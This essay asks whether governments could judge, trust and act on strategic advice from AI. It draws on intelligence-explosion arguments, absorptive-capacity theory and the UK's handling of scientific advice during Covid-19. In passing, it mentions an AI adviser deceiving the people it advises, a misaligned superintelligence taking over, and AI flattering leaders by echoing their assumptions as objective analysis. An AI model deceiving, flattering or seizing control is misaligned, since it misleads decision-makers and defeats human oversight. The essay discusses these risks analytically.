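# Can Institutions Use Strategic Advice from AI?

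## Why might good AI advice go unused?

Strategic advice is about which goals to pursue and which large, hard-to-reverse course to take. A government needs such advice when deciding whether to sign an arms treaty or close its schools in an epidemic. AI systems already provide plenty of help with routine tasks, such as summarising long documents. They may soon give strategic advice too, and it may be better than any human expert's. Governments and other institutions would benefit only if the people in charge could tell that the advice was good, rely on it to the right degree and act on it in time.

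A South Korean journalist asked how anyone could tell whether a president with an AI assistant was still in control or was simply endorsing the AI's conclusion. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026), a computer scientist who writes on AI policy, saw "no simple way to surveil for good use" and emphasized the network of people who hold a leader to account. Bryson added that anyone can look up the sources a chatbot cites, but somebody has to set aside the resources to do it.

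The difficulties described here would remain even if an AI adviser were competent and honest. Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, deals with the risk that an adviser might deceive the people it advises.

### The intelligence explosion

Good strategic advice would matter most during an intelligence explosion, when AI that does research speeds up technological progress many times over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that one is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade.

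Their argument rests on two growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the effective number of AI researchers would grow about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets roughly ten times cheaper each year while the hardware for running models expands about 2.5 times. As long as AI contributes little to research, its growth barely affects total effort. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers do, total effort starts to grow at nearly the AI rate. In their model, which allows for new ideas getting harder to find, a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, it rises ten-million-fold. That is far more than required, so progress could be that fast even with slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, although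 they assumed the tenfold allowance for such delays rather than measuring it.

People would not think or make decisions any faster if AI sped up the pace of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of change at the ordinary pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would meanwhile have to make decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space, and many of those decisions would be hard to undo.

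### The case for leaving the work to AI

One response is to put these problems off until AI can help with them. An argument for waiting, which MacAskill and Moorhouse accept only for some kinds of work, is that alignment is the only problem worth working on today. If the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is badly misaligned, it will take over, and preparing for other challenges will have been pointless. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for work such as searching for new drugs by hand, which achieves little of lasting value if AI will soon search much faster.

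Researchers at Forethought, the organisation that published their paper, have applied a milder version to strategy research. *Which questions can't we punt?* is based on the expectation that AI will eventually multiply humanity's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Any question that can wait until shortly after that point will then get far more attention than anyone can give it now, so researchers should concentrate on the decisions that arrive sooner.

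In the comments on *Which questions can't we punt?*, one reader accepted the case for leaving some questions to later AI but thought it weaker than it looks. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI later does a hundred times as much work on a question, and otherwise adds nothing appreciable. Today's work keeps less than a hundredth of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value roughly halves. The reader thought this justified shifting some effort but hardly justified dropping the question. If the chance were 90 per cent, the expected value would fall to about a tenth, but the reader doubted that anyone could often be so confident. Outsiders might lack access to the AI, its engineering might improve much faster than its conceptual thinking, or the analysis might be needed early because ideas take time to spread. A co-author replied that tools for strategic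 thinking are an obvious thing to build, and that for some questions 90 per cent is a safe bet.

How long ideas take to spread depends on the audience, and more AI research does not automatically shorten that time. The argument for waiting is that capable AI advisers will exist, that they will give good advice about the coming challenges, and that institutions will use this advice in time, so today's work on those challenges is unnecessary. People who make this argument usually defend the claims about AI but tend to leave the claim about institutions unstated, and evidence about AI progress cannot establish that claim alone. *Which questions can't we punt?* itself warns against assuming that everyone will be quick to defer to AI strategic advice.

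### Why officials might not use it

Part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply would hold even if officials followed all the AI advice they received. Some dangers come too early for a superintelligence to help, and some opportunities are gone by the time it exists. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country. The group would then control the later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to reverse the coup. Similarly, rival states might agree to share the gains from superintelligence while neither knows which will develop it first, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards.

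MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why officials might not use good AI advice. Officials may lack access to the best systems when they need them, because of procurement rules or worries about data privacy. They may have access but not use it, because they are unfamiliar with the systems or don't trust them. They may also expect to dislike the advice even if it is correct, and follow only the parts that appeal to their intuition. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that governments could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet officials choose advisers to a significant extent for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity.

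The observation about loyalty is the most telling of these because it does not depend on any guess about future AI. If having good human advice readily available has not been enough, adding more good advice from AI may not be enough either. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer no study to support the observation, and leaders can have good reasons to want loyal aides, such as a lower risk of leaks. A preference for loyalty could also affect which AI a leader consults. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". An honest system would not do that, but a leader who wanted their assumptions confirmed could use another system.

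Leaders may also reject correct advice because they dislike it. This is a failure when a minister refuses to believe that a policy will fail because the news is unwelcome. But strategic advice also covers goals, and an elected government may reject a recommended goal without making a mistake. Counting every refusal as a failure would therefore be misleading.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who know AI can argue skilfully for almost any view may become warier of argument in general. That wariness is a sensible defence against manipulation, but it would also lead people to reject good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the pace and complexity of events to make it harder for officials to decide between conflicting pieces of AI advice, even where much of it is accurate.

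### How good the advice was by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had considerable though uneven strategic ability, so it is not too early to ask why its good advice might go unused. In forecasting, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how AI models and people ranked 30 live crowdfunding ventures by the money each would raise. The best model's ranking correlated 0.74 with the outcome, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for the human evaluators. However, ranking ventures is only a small part of strategy.

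Advice on what to do is harder to score, and the models looked weaker at it. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 business specialists to write 413 problems based on cases they knew first-hand, each with a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Specialists then graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. The strongest model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9 per cent of the problems, while human experts solved 92.4 per cent of a subset of 33. The comparison favours the humans in several ways. The specialists had to rewrite each problem until a smaller AI model missed at least 40 per cent of the checklist, the models worked without tools or files, and the human answers came from the same people who had written the questions and checklists. The true gap is probably smaller, but these choices are unlikely to explain all of it.

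A test on ordinary research work supports the same conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular tasks of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The tasks included planning research projects, and the leading models scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

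Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists a few reasons to expect AI's strategic judgement to trail its other skills: developers cannot easily generate correct answers to train on, few humans are competent to grade the attempts, and the training data contain few examples of excellent strategic thinking. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* similarly argues that if AI is worse at philosophy than at AI research, the intelligence explosion will by default arrive before anyone has solved the philosophical problems it raises. On that view, good advice might also come late, leaving institutions even less time to use it.

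### Judging, trusting and acting

Uptake means turning advice into a decision and carrying that decision out. This happens in three stages, in which the people in charge have to judge correctly that the advice is good, trust it enough to rely on it when a lot is at stake, and act on it while action can still help. Management scholars study a similar sequence in firms under the name "absorptive capacity", which is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it.

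Advice can persuade decision-makers and still not be acted on in time. A minister may find an analysis convincing but refuse to stake the government on it, or a cabinet may accept a plan but pass the law a year too late. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between trust and action in an experiment with 572 people. Some of the participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after chatting with an AI model, chatting with another participant, or receiving no advice. They rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human one, by 0.92 standard deviations, and its advice as more convincing. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

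When the AI and the human advisers named a sum, their suggestions were almost identical, at about £36, which may explain why neither group of donors gave more than the other. That similarity does not explain why the better-liked adviser failed to bring donors closer to the suggested amount. The experiment is weak evidence about governments, because there is no correct amount to give to charity and a small donation is very different from a cabinet decision. It does show that people can think highly of an adviser and still act much as they would have without the advice.

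An example with invented figures shows why the later stages matter so much. Suppose the AI adviser is right 90% of the time. When it is right, officials recognise this 60% of the time. They trust the advice enough to adopt it in 70% of those cases, and they carry it out in time in half of the cases where they adopt it. Multiplying these figures gives about a 19% chance that the institution ends up doing the right thing because of the advice.

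| Invented case | Adviser is right | Officials recognise it | They trust it | They carry it out in time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| More accurate adviser | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Officials who judge better | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The more accurate adviser makes 90% fewer mistakes, but the result barely changes. Even a perfect adviser could not raise it above 0.21, because the other three figures multiply to 0.21. Improving officials' judgement raises the result more because their judgement had more room to improve. The table does not show how hard each improvement would be, and teaching officials to judge better might be much harder than building a better model.

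Officials could also follow any advice from a source they trust without judging it, as most patients do with a surgeon. With the starting figures, the chance of doing the right thing would rise to about 0.32. But they would also follow wrong advice with a probability of 0.035, which might be too high for an irreversible decision.

The table also changes one figure at a time, and in reality the figures may move together. A more accurate adviser may also explain itself better, and if that raised recognition from 0.6 to 0.75, the result would be 0.26, higher than anything in the table. It might earn more trust too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could build up a record on questions with checkable answers, and that people might then trust it on questions without them. But recognition could also fall, because officials may find it harder to tell good advice from bad the further an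 adviser's reasoning goes beyond what they know. With these invented figures, a fall in recognition from 0.6 to just under 0.55 would cancel the whole gain from the more accurate adviser.

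## What is absorptive capacity, and does the idea fit governments and AI?

Officials can judge advice better when they already know something about its subject. Scholars have studied this effect in industrial firms since the late 1980s. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm's absorptive capacity depends largely on what it already knows.

They started from research on individual memory. People remember a new idea by linking it to ideas they already hold, so someone with more relevant knowledge learns faster. For example, students who knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. Knowing a subject slightly helps little, because learners who stop practising one type of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next type. By this reasoning, a minister would gain little from one afternoon's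 briefing on an unfamiliar science.

A firm can employ many knowledgeable people and still absorb little, because the people who find knowledge have to get it to the people who can use it. Some firms rely on gatekeepers, who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues, much as a chief scientific adviser does in a government. Cohen and Levinthal warned that the colleagues still need enough background to understand the explanation. They also thought a single gatekeeper would work badly when a field changes fast and nobody knows which department will need a given finding, and that more people should then follow the research themselves.

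### Why capacity depends on the past

Knowledge gained in one period makes learning easier in the next. It also helps a firm interpret early signs that a technology will matter. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses both advantages. It misses the signs, so it sees no reason to invest, and if it later decides to invest after all, it has to spend more to catch up. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". They point out that it can happen even to a firm that always acts rationally, because a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge how valuable that capacity is.

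A government could lock itself out of AI advice in the same way. Officials who never used AI for serious analysis would have little basis for noticing that its advice had become better than their own. The comparison is imperfect, because AI companies advertise their progress and even officials with no expertise can hear about it. But a finance ministry official can't learn from general news about AI whether it has become good at tax policy.

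Firms can try to buy the capacity they lack by hiring specialists, paying consultants or taking over another company, but Cohen and Levinthal expected limited success where the new knowledge has to fit in with the firm's other work. Newcomers do not know the firm's routines and needs, or who can help with what, and they learn most of this only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite a finding that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate. A ministry that hired a team of AI specialists in the middle of a crisis would probably have the same problem.

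### The model

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already expressed the argument as an equation:

z = M + γ(θ·ΣM_others + T)

- z is the new technical knowledge that a firm gains in a given period.
- M is the firm's own research.
- ΣM_others is the research of all the other firms in its industry, added together.
- θ is the share of that research which leaks out to competitors, from 0 to 1.
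- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the work of universities and government laboratories.
- γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the available outside knowledge that it can use, also from 0 to 1.

The firm's own research produces knowledge directly and also raises γ. If anybody could understand the outside knowledge without training, a firm could absorb it all without doing any research. The harder the knowledge is to learn, the less of it a firm can absorb with a given amount of research, and the more additional research raises γ.

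Cohen and Levinthal list several things that make knowledge hard for a firm to absorb. The knowledge may be complex, or nobody may have written it down. It may belong to a fast-moving field and build on earlier findings that the firm has not followed. It may also come from people who were not thinking about the firm's needs, as when a university publishes basic research.

Advice from AI would be easy to absorb in some of these respects and hard in others. An AI adviser can tailor its advice to one ministry's situation, put it in writing and answer questions about it. But during an intelligence explosion, research would advance so quickly that the advice might rest on a long chain of recent findings that no official had time to learn.

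In an example with invented figures, two ministries each do 10 units of their own research and learn nothing from other ministries, so θ is zero. One can absorb 5 per cent of outside knowledge and the other 30 per cent. AI then increases the outside knowledge available to both from 100 units to 1,000.

| Absorptive capacity (γ) | Knowledge gained when T = 100 | Knowledge gained when T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
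| 0.05 | 15 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 310 |

Both ministries learn more, but the better prepared one is now ahead by 250 units instead of 25. More outside knowledge therefore makes absorptive capacity more valuable. The gap shrinks if AI also raises the weaker ministry's γ, for example by explaining difficult material so well that this ministry can absorb 30 per cent too. It would then gain 310 units without years of preparation, so the value of preparation depends largely on whether AI can supply the capacity that its users lack.

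The equation also assumes that a ministry absorbs the same share of outside knowledge no matter how much there is. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, call this unsatisfactory. The assumption is especially doubtful for officials, who have a fixed number of hours to read. If a tenfold increase in reports cut the absorbed share to a tenth, the ministry would learn no more than before.

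Leahy and Neary discuss an alternative model by Kamien and Zang, in which the share of outside research a firm absorbs falls as that research grows. Kamien and Zang designed it for research by rival firms, but it can also be used here. If x is the firm's own research, X is the outside research and δ is the difficulty of absorbing it, the firm can use (1 − δ) · x^δ · X^(1 − δ). With x at 10 and δ at 0.5, raising X tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, increases the absorbed amount only about threefold, from about 16 to 50. The share absorbed drops from 16 to 5 per cent. But an additional unit of the firm's own research now adds about 2.4 units of absorbed knowledge, compared with 0.8 before. So preparation still becomes more valuable as outside knowledge grows, though by much less than in Cohen and Levinthal's version.

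Organisations with little capacity will not necessarily be keener to build it. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, apply the theory to whole countries and suggest that when capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to catch up. This could happen if a small amount of study produced no understanding at all, because having more outside knowledge to study would not change that. Countries close to the frontier would then keep benefiting from new knowledge while the rest fell further behind. Aghion and Jaravel also describe an opposing effect, in which a country far behind makes a bigger leap each time one of its industries catches up.

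### How strong is the evidence from firms?

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe how much firms learned, so they tested the theory by looking at research spending. If firms do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal combined a survey of research managers with data on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing. They treated basic sciences such as physics as harder to absorb than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic research is less directed at firms' needs.

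Their results mostly fitted the prediction. Firms spent more on research where managers rated the basic sciences as more relevant to their industry, while the applied sciences had no such effect. Knowledge from universities was associated with the most spending, followed by knowledge from government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, in the order they had predicted. Computer science was an exception. They had classed it as applied, but firms spent more on research where managers rated it as more relevant. They suggested that its fast pace made it harder to follow, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

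Research spending is also an ambiguous measure of how much absorptive capacity matters. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) models two competing firms and finds that strong learning effects can reduce research. When a rival is good at absorbing findings that leak out, a firm gives more away by doing research, so it does less. In the model, learning effects increase research only if they are weak or the market is small.

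Leahy and Neary cite later studies that looked more directly at who benefits from outside knowledge. Evidence from industries in thirteen rich countries and from individual firms supports the idea of absorptive capacity. They also cite a finding that local firms learned most from foreign-owned ones where the technological gap between them was smallest. If the same is true of advice, officials might learn least from an AI adviser that is far ahead of them. This is only an analogy, because an honest adviser, unlike a foreign competitor, tries to be understood.

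### Understanding advice and acting on it

An organisation may understand outside knowledge and still carry on as before. Management scholars distinguish between potential and realised absorptive capacity, a distinction that Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, traces to a 2002 paper by Zahra and George. Potential absorptive capacity is the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, while realised absorptive capacity is the ability to transform and use it. If a health ministry's scientists understood a new vaccine strategy but the ministry could not change its contracts, budget and staffing to carry it out, the ministry would have potential capacity but lack realised capacity.

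Pedota also describes a 2018 scheme by Song and colleagues that divides absorbing knowledge into three functions. The "radar" scans the outside world and recognises valuable knowledge. The "processor" works through this knowledge and combines it with what the organisation already knows. The "converter-transmitter" translates the result and spreads it to the people who need it. In a government, a research unit might do the first two jobs well but write reports that ministers can't follow.

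Both schemes deal with whether an organisation can understand and use knowledge, but they barely cover trust. A firm can often test a new alloy before relying on it, but a cabinet cannot test an arms treaty in a laboratory, so ministers may understand the advice and have the means to carry it out, yet still not dare to. Absorptive capacity therefore explains more about whether governments can judge strategic advice and act on it than about whether they will trust it.

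Critics' more basic complaint is that the concept is vague and that scholars treat it as a thing organisations possess instead of a label for many separate activities. Its popularity has probably made this worse. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 publications cited the idea in its first twenty years, across several fields with different interpretations of it.

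For governments, the vagueness can lead to a circular argument. Someone sees that a ministry ignored good advice, concludes that it lacked absorptive capacity, and then uses that lack to explain why it ignored the advice. To avoid this, a researcher has to measure capacity separately from the outcome, and preferably beforehand, for instance by counting the staff who have relevant training or timing how long a report takes to reach a minister. The γ in the equation helps work out what the theory implies, but it does not solve this problem. Knowledge has no natural unit, so a value such as 0.3 does not describe any real ministry.

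### AI as a second learner

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that people do the learning. Pedota argues that this no longer holds in firms that use AI, where a machine also takes in outside knowledge and learns differently. People connect new ideas to old ones, so they learn best when a subject is close to what they already know. An AI system finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data and can connect distant fields. Pedota argues that a firm's past still matters, but that it now includes all the data the firm has collected, which can help the firm learn about subjects outside its staff's expertise.

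Pedota first collected published research on AI and knowledge in firms and sorted its claims into themes. One theme was that AI could help with all three functions that Song and colleagues describe. Another was that a firm needs knowledge about AI to get this help, including technical skill, awareness of what data the system needs and ways for departments to work together. A third was the dangers, such as biased data, models that go out of date and reasoning that nobody can fully explain.

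Pedota then conducted 40 interviews, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, with managers and technical staff at eight Italian companies that treat AI as a core asset. Their businesses included credit scoring, medical ultrasound and generating creative content. From these interviews Pedota proposed four additions to the theory:

- A firm's accumulated data are part of its knowledge base, whatever subject they concern.
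- Gathering and managing data takes effort of its own, which competes for resources with the ordinary search for knowledge.
- AI can store some of the know-how that experienced staff cannot easily put into words, so that colleagues can use it and the firm keeps it when they leave.
- Firms need "cognitive duality", the ability to combine expertise in a subject with knowledge of how AI works.

The last of these is the most relevant to advice. The head of innovation at one firm said that in ten years they had not seen a deep-learning specialist who understood a business problem well enough to produce a disruptive innovation, and that people who know their own field perfectly often cannot explain what they need from AI. According to Pedota, subject experts who understand AI can notice when changed conditions have made a model unreliable, and AI can alert them when their own assumptions are out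 of date. One person can have both kinds of knowledge, but more often specialists in each have to work together closely.

These interviews are better evidence of how people in the AI business think than of how much AI improves learning. All eight firms sell and use AI, so the people interviewed had reasons to speak well of it. Pedota did not measure whether firms with more data or closer teamwork learned more, and recommends that others test this. The firms all had fewer than 250 employees, which makes them very different from a government. Pedota first submitted the paper in July 2024, so some of the interviews probably concern much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

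The claim about data also applies less to an AI adviser. A credit-scoring firm trains a model on its own records, so a bigger archive gives it a better model. A general-purpose adviser acquires most of its knowledge before a ministry starts to use it. The ministry's files would still give it information about local circumstances, but a ministry with poor archives could consult the same adviser as one with excellent archives.

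A ministry that acquires an AI system still needs staff who can absorb knowledge, as long as people make the decisions. The weaker ministry in the example gained 60 of the 1,000 units of knowledge available outside. Suppose it acquires an AI system that absorbs 400 units, none of which the staff already know. If the staff take in a tenth of those, they gain another 40 units, for a total of 100. If they took in all of them, they would have 460. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how well knowledge passes from the system to the staff, which is also affected by what the staff already know.

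The ministry could get around this by letting the system act on what it has learned. A chief executive Pedota interviewed said the firm never builds algorithms that take over decisions "except for super-rare cases". A government might delegate routine decisions more readily, but people have the most reason to keep strategic decisions for themselves.

### From firms to governments

Cohen and Levinthal's definition refers to "commercial ends", and their model assumes that firms invest in research to make a profit. If a firm absorbs too little, its sales will eventually fall. They thought that in some industries, such as semiconductors, only firms that aggressively pursued new technology survived, while firms facing weaker competition could wait until something went wrong. Governments face even less pressure. A ministry that ignores useful knowledge does not go bankrupt, and voters judge a government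 on many issues at once, often years after the decision. A government could therefore remain locked out of a field for longer than a firm could. It does get some clear signals, such as a lost war or a rise in unemployment, but these come too late to help with decisions that can't be undone.

Governments also have to settle what they are trying to achieve. *AI adoption and diffusion in public administration* (Madan and Ashok, 2023) starts from the view that public managers work out goals with politicians and citizens, and that these goals can conflict. AI might help a tax authority catch more fraud but reduce taxpayers' privacy, and people who understand the system equally well may disagree about whether to use it. This makes γ hard to interpret for a government. If a firm fails to use profitable knowledge, that is evidence of low capacity, but a government may understand advice and reject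 it because it does not share the goal. Researchers should therefore judge capacity by whether officials can explain the advice and its likely consequences, rather than by the share of it they follow.

Leadership turnover is another difference between governments and firms. Madan and Ashok write that public bodies must cope with constant policy changes and election cycles. On Cohen and Levinthal's account, a new minister brings knowledge gained elsewhere but needs time to learn how the ministry works, and may leave soon after learning it. Permanent staff may preserve a ministry's potential capacity through this turnover, but its realised capacity is more fragile because it depends on ministers who are willing and able to change course. Firms replace their chief executives too, but a new chief executive usually inherits the aim of making money, while a new minister may have won office by promising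 to reverse the previous policy.

None of these differences affects the central claim about prior knowledge, which rests on how people learn and should apply to officials as much as to engineers. According to the theory, a firm builds absorptive capacity largely as a by-product of doing its own research. The nearest equivalent in a ministry is the analysis its staff do themselves. If AI takes over that analysis, the ministry saves work but may lose some of its ability to judge what the AI produces.

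Suppose that relying on AI halves both the better prepared ministry's own research, from 10 units to 5, and its γ, from 0.3 to 0.15. With 1,000 units of outside knowledge available, the equation gives a gain of 155 units instead of 310. However, if AI is also the reason that outside knowledge grew from 100 units to 1,000, the ministry is still much better off than before, when it gained 40 units. It would be better off still if its staff had kept up their own analysis. The halving is an invented figure, and officials who used AI as a tutor might become more knowledgeable instead.

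There is little direct evidence about public bodies. Madan and Ashok reviewed 73 publications on AI in public administration and identified absorptive capacity as one factor that influences whether public bodies adopt AI. But only seven of the publications were quantitative, and 58 per cent were conceptual papers or literature reviews. The review therefore shows that researchers consider absorptive capacity important, but provides much less evidence of how large its effect is. Madan and Ashok also searched the literature in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and the typical applications in the publications were tasks such as automating processes and reviewing documents. A ministry that is ready to automate its paperwork may not be ready to weigh an AI's advice on a treaty.

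A better test would compare governments that started with different levels of expertise and then received much the same outside knowledge at the same time. No such comparison exists for strategic advice from AI, but the Covid-19 pandemic came close to providing one for advice from human scientists.

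## What did the pandemic show about governments' use of expert advice?

During the pandemic, the UK government decided on restrictions for England, while the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their own decisions because health is a devolved responsibility. All four relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings scientists together to advise on a crisis. Some had more people who could interpret its advice than others, so comparing the four is a rough test of whether having such people makes a difference.

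The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, took evidence from ministers and scientists in all four nations. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, concludes that SAGE gave high-quality advice throughout. Yet the inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the four governments' response as repeatedly "too little, too late". If both judgements are right, much of what went wrong happened between the scientists' advice and the governments' decisions.

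### How advice reached ministers

SAGE has no permanent members, and its chairs invite scientists to suit each emergency. It first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020 and held 105 meetings over the next two years, with contributions from more than 350 scientists. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, co-chaired it.

Specialist sub-groups did most of the detailed work. One of them, SPI-M-O, compared models of the epidemic from several universities, and another, SPI-B, studied how people were likely to behave. SAGE combined their findings with other evidence, and its secretariat wrote minutes that stated a single consensus view. Vallance and Whitty then briefed the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, and other ministers. Officials from government departments could also observe SAGE's meetings and report back.

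Vallance and Whitty were intermediaries between experts and decision-makers. Johnson told the Inquiry that they did "an excellent job" of presenting the science in a way politicians could use. They also kept ministers' discussions from the other scientists, which protected the scientists from political pressure but left them with little idea of what became of their work. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said its advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole".

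Relying on a few intermediaries was riskier in the smaller governments. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for its ministers until 27 April 2020, partly because Ian Young, the scientist who set it up, had been ill from mid-February to late March. In Scotland, the Chief Medical Officer attended only 8 of the 40 meetings of the government's own advisory group in 2020. In Wales, Public Health Wales normally advised ministers only through the Chief Medical Officer. Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, could not rule out that hearing its views more directly would have changed what ministers did. These cases support Cohen and Levinthal's warning against relying on a single gatekeeper when knowledge changes fast.

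### Advising without knowing the aim

Hallett found that the UK government did not give its scientists clear objectives or tell them which measures it had ruled out. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether politicians would accept such radical measures. The modellers had to guess what ministers would accept, so they spent less time on lockdowns in early March 2020 than they should have, which limited what ministers could learn about the alternatives.

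The Welsh Government had a similar problem. Robert Hoyle, one of its scientific advisers, asked at his first meeting what the strategy was. The answer was essentially to reduce harm, and Hoyle was never convinced that it became any clearer. A scientist can't work out from an aim like that how many weeks of closed schools a government would accept to prevent a given number of deaths.

Officials also struggled to ask useful questions. Vallance said they often wanted more detail than the evidence could support, and requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Other requests were so vague that scientists had to clarify them before starting work, which delayed the answers. Some departments sent requests straight to SAGE's sub-groups, with deadlines that one chair called "almost impossible".

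This improved once officials and scientists worked together more closely. In the summer of 2020 they set up a system to sort and track requests. From December the head of the Covid-19 Taskforce, which led the response across government, attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings. The modellers then got a better idea of which policies were conceivable, more than ten months after SAGE had begun meeting.

In January 2020 nobody yet knew what was achievable, so ministers could not have set their aims and left the scientists to work out the rest. Freedman (2020), in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid-19*, makes this point about war, where politicians need to know which objectives are feasible before they choose them. Aims and advice have to develop together, through repeated conversations between the people responsible for each.

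### Welcome advice in early 2020

Freedman, a war scholar who served on the official Iraq War inquiry, argues that governments can also go wrong by accepting advice they like. On 25 February 2020 SAGE noted evidence from Hong Kong, Wuhan and Singapore that closing schools, isolating households and keeping people apart could reduce R to about 1. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, so an epidemic stops growing when R falls to 1. SAGE's modellers then called it a "political decision" whether to start with strict measures and relax them, or start with a few and add more.

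SAGE came to recommend adding measures gradually, even though its minutes of 27 February noted that earlier or combined measures would have more effect. The scientific reason for going gradually was that it would show what each measure achieved. But according to Freedman, SAGE's case rested more on doubts about whether people would obey strict rules, and for how long.

The advice suited ministers, who faced enormous economic costs and wanted more time. They were also well placed to question it, because politicians are practised at judging what the public will put up with. Freedman argues that they should have noticed the public mood shifting in the first half of March, as people grew afraid of infection and saw what other countries were doing. On 13 March, SAGE's behavioural scientists warned that parts of the public would lose trust if the UK did not adopt measures they had seen abroad.

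New evidence then changed SAGE's advice. Travellers returning from Italy and Spain had started many outbreaks, and there was too little testing to detect them quickly. A study from Imperial College London, which SAGE received on 13 March, showed that the epidemic was further advanced than expected and that hospitals would not cope without prompt action. The government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

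Freedman compares this with the British intelligence assessments of 2002, which wrongly concluded that Iraq probably had chemical and biological weapons. Much of the evidence was "sporadic and patchy", but it supported the government's tough policy towards Iraq. In July ministers' officials asked the Joint Intelligence Committee how Iraq might use such weapons in a war, and in September they asked how to present the evidence to the public. Both questions rested on the assumption that Iraq had the weapons. It would have been better to ask what hard evidence there was and how United Nations inspectors could check it. When the inspectors later found little, the committee already had the explanation that Iraq was good at hiding things.

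Freedman acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The intelligence committee had sparse information about one question, while SAGE had to combine several sciences in a fast-moving crisis. SAGE also changed its advice within weeks, whereas the committee did not reassess its view even as inspections found little. Freedman was writing in mid-2020, when SAGE's minutes were public but little was known about ministers' discussions. Hallett later found that ministers did not generally question the advice except through their chief advisers, which supports the argument.

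Ministers also presented the advice as if it settled what the policy should be. Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, they used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences. Vallance said that people at times wanted to "slightly hide behind" the science. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, defended the phrase, saying that politicians considered the advice and then made the decisions. But the phrase suggests that the science supports only one policy. Sweden's leading epidemiologist recommended much milder measures, and by the summer Sweden had more deaths than its more cautious neighbours but less economic damage. Choosing between these approaches still meant deciding how to weigh deaths against economic damage.

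### What the delay cost

The Inquiry's summary says that lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that modelling shows this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The Inquiry calculated that number from the 48 per cent reduction in deaths estimated by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of February 2026, identified two problems. The report's executive summary overstated the certainty of the result by saying that modelling had "established" the reduction. The model had also moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the figure does not show the effect of moving the lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive. But Connah pointed out that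 the main report had said an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths, and maintained that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence. The Inquiry dropped the qualification when it condensed 800 pages into a short summary, and officials can do the same just as easily when they condense scientific advice for a minister.

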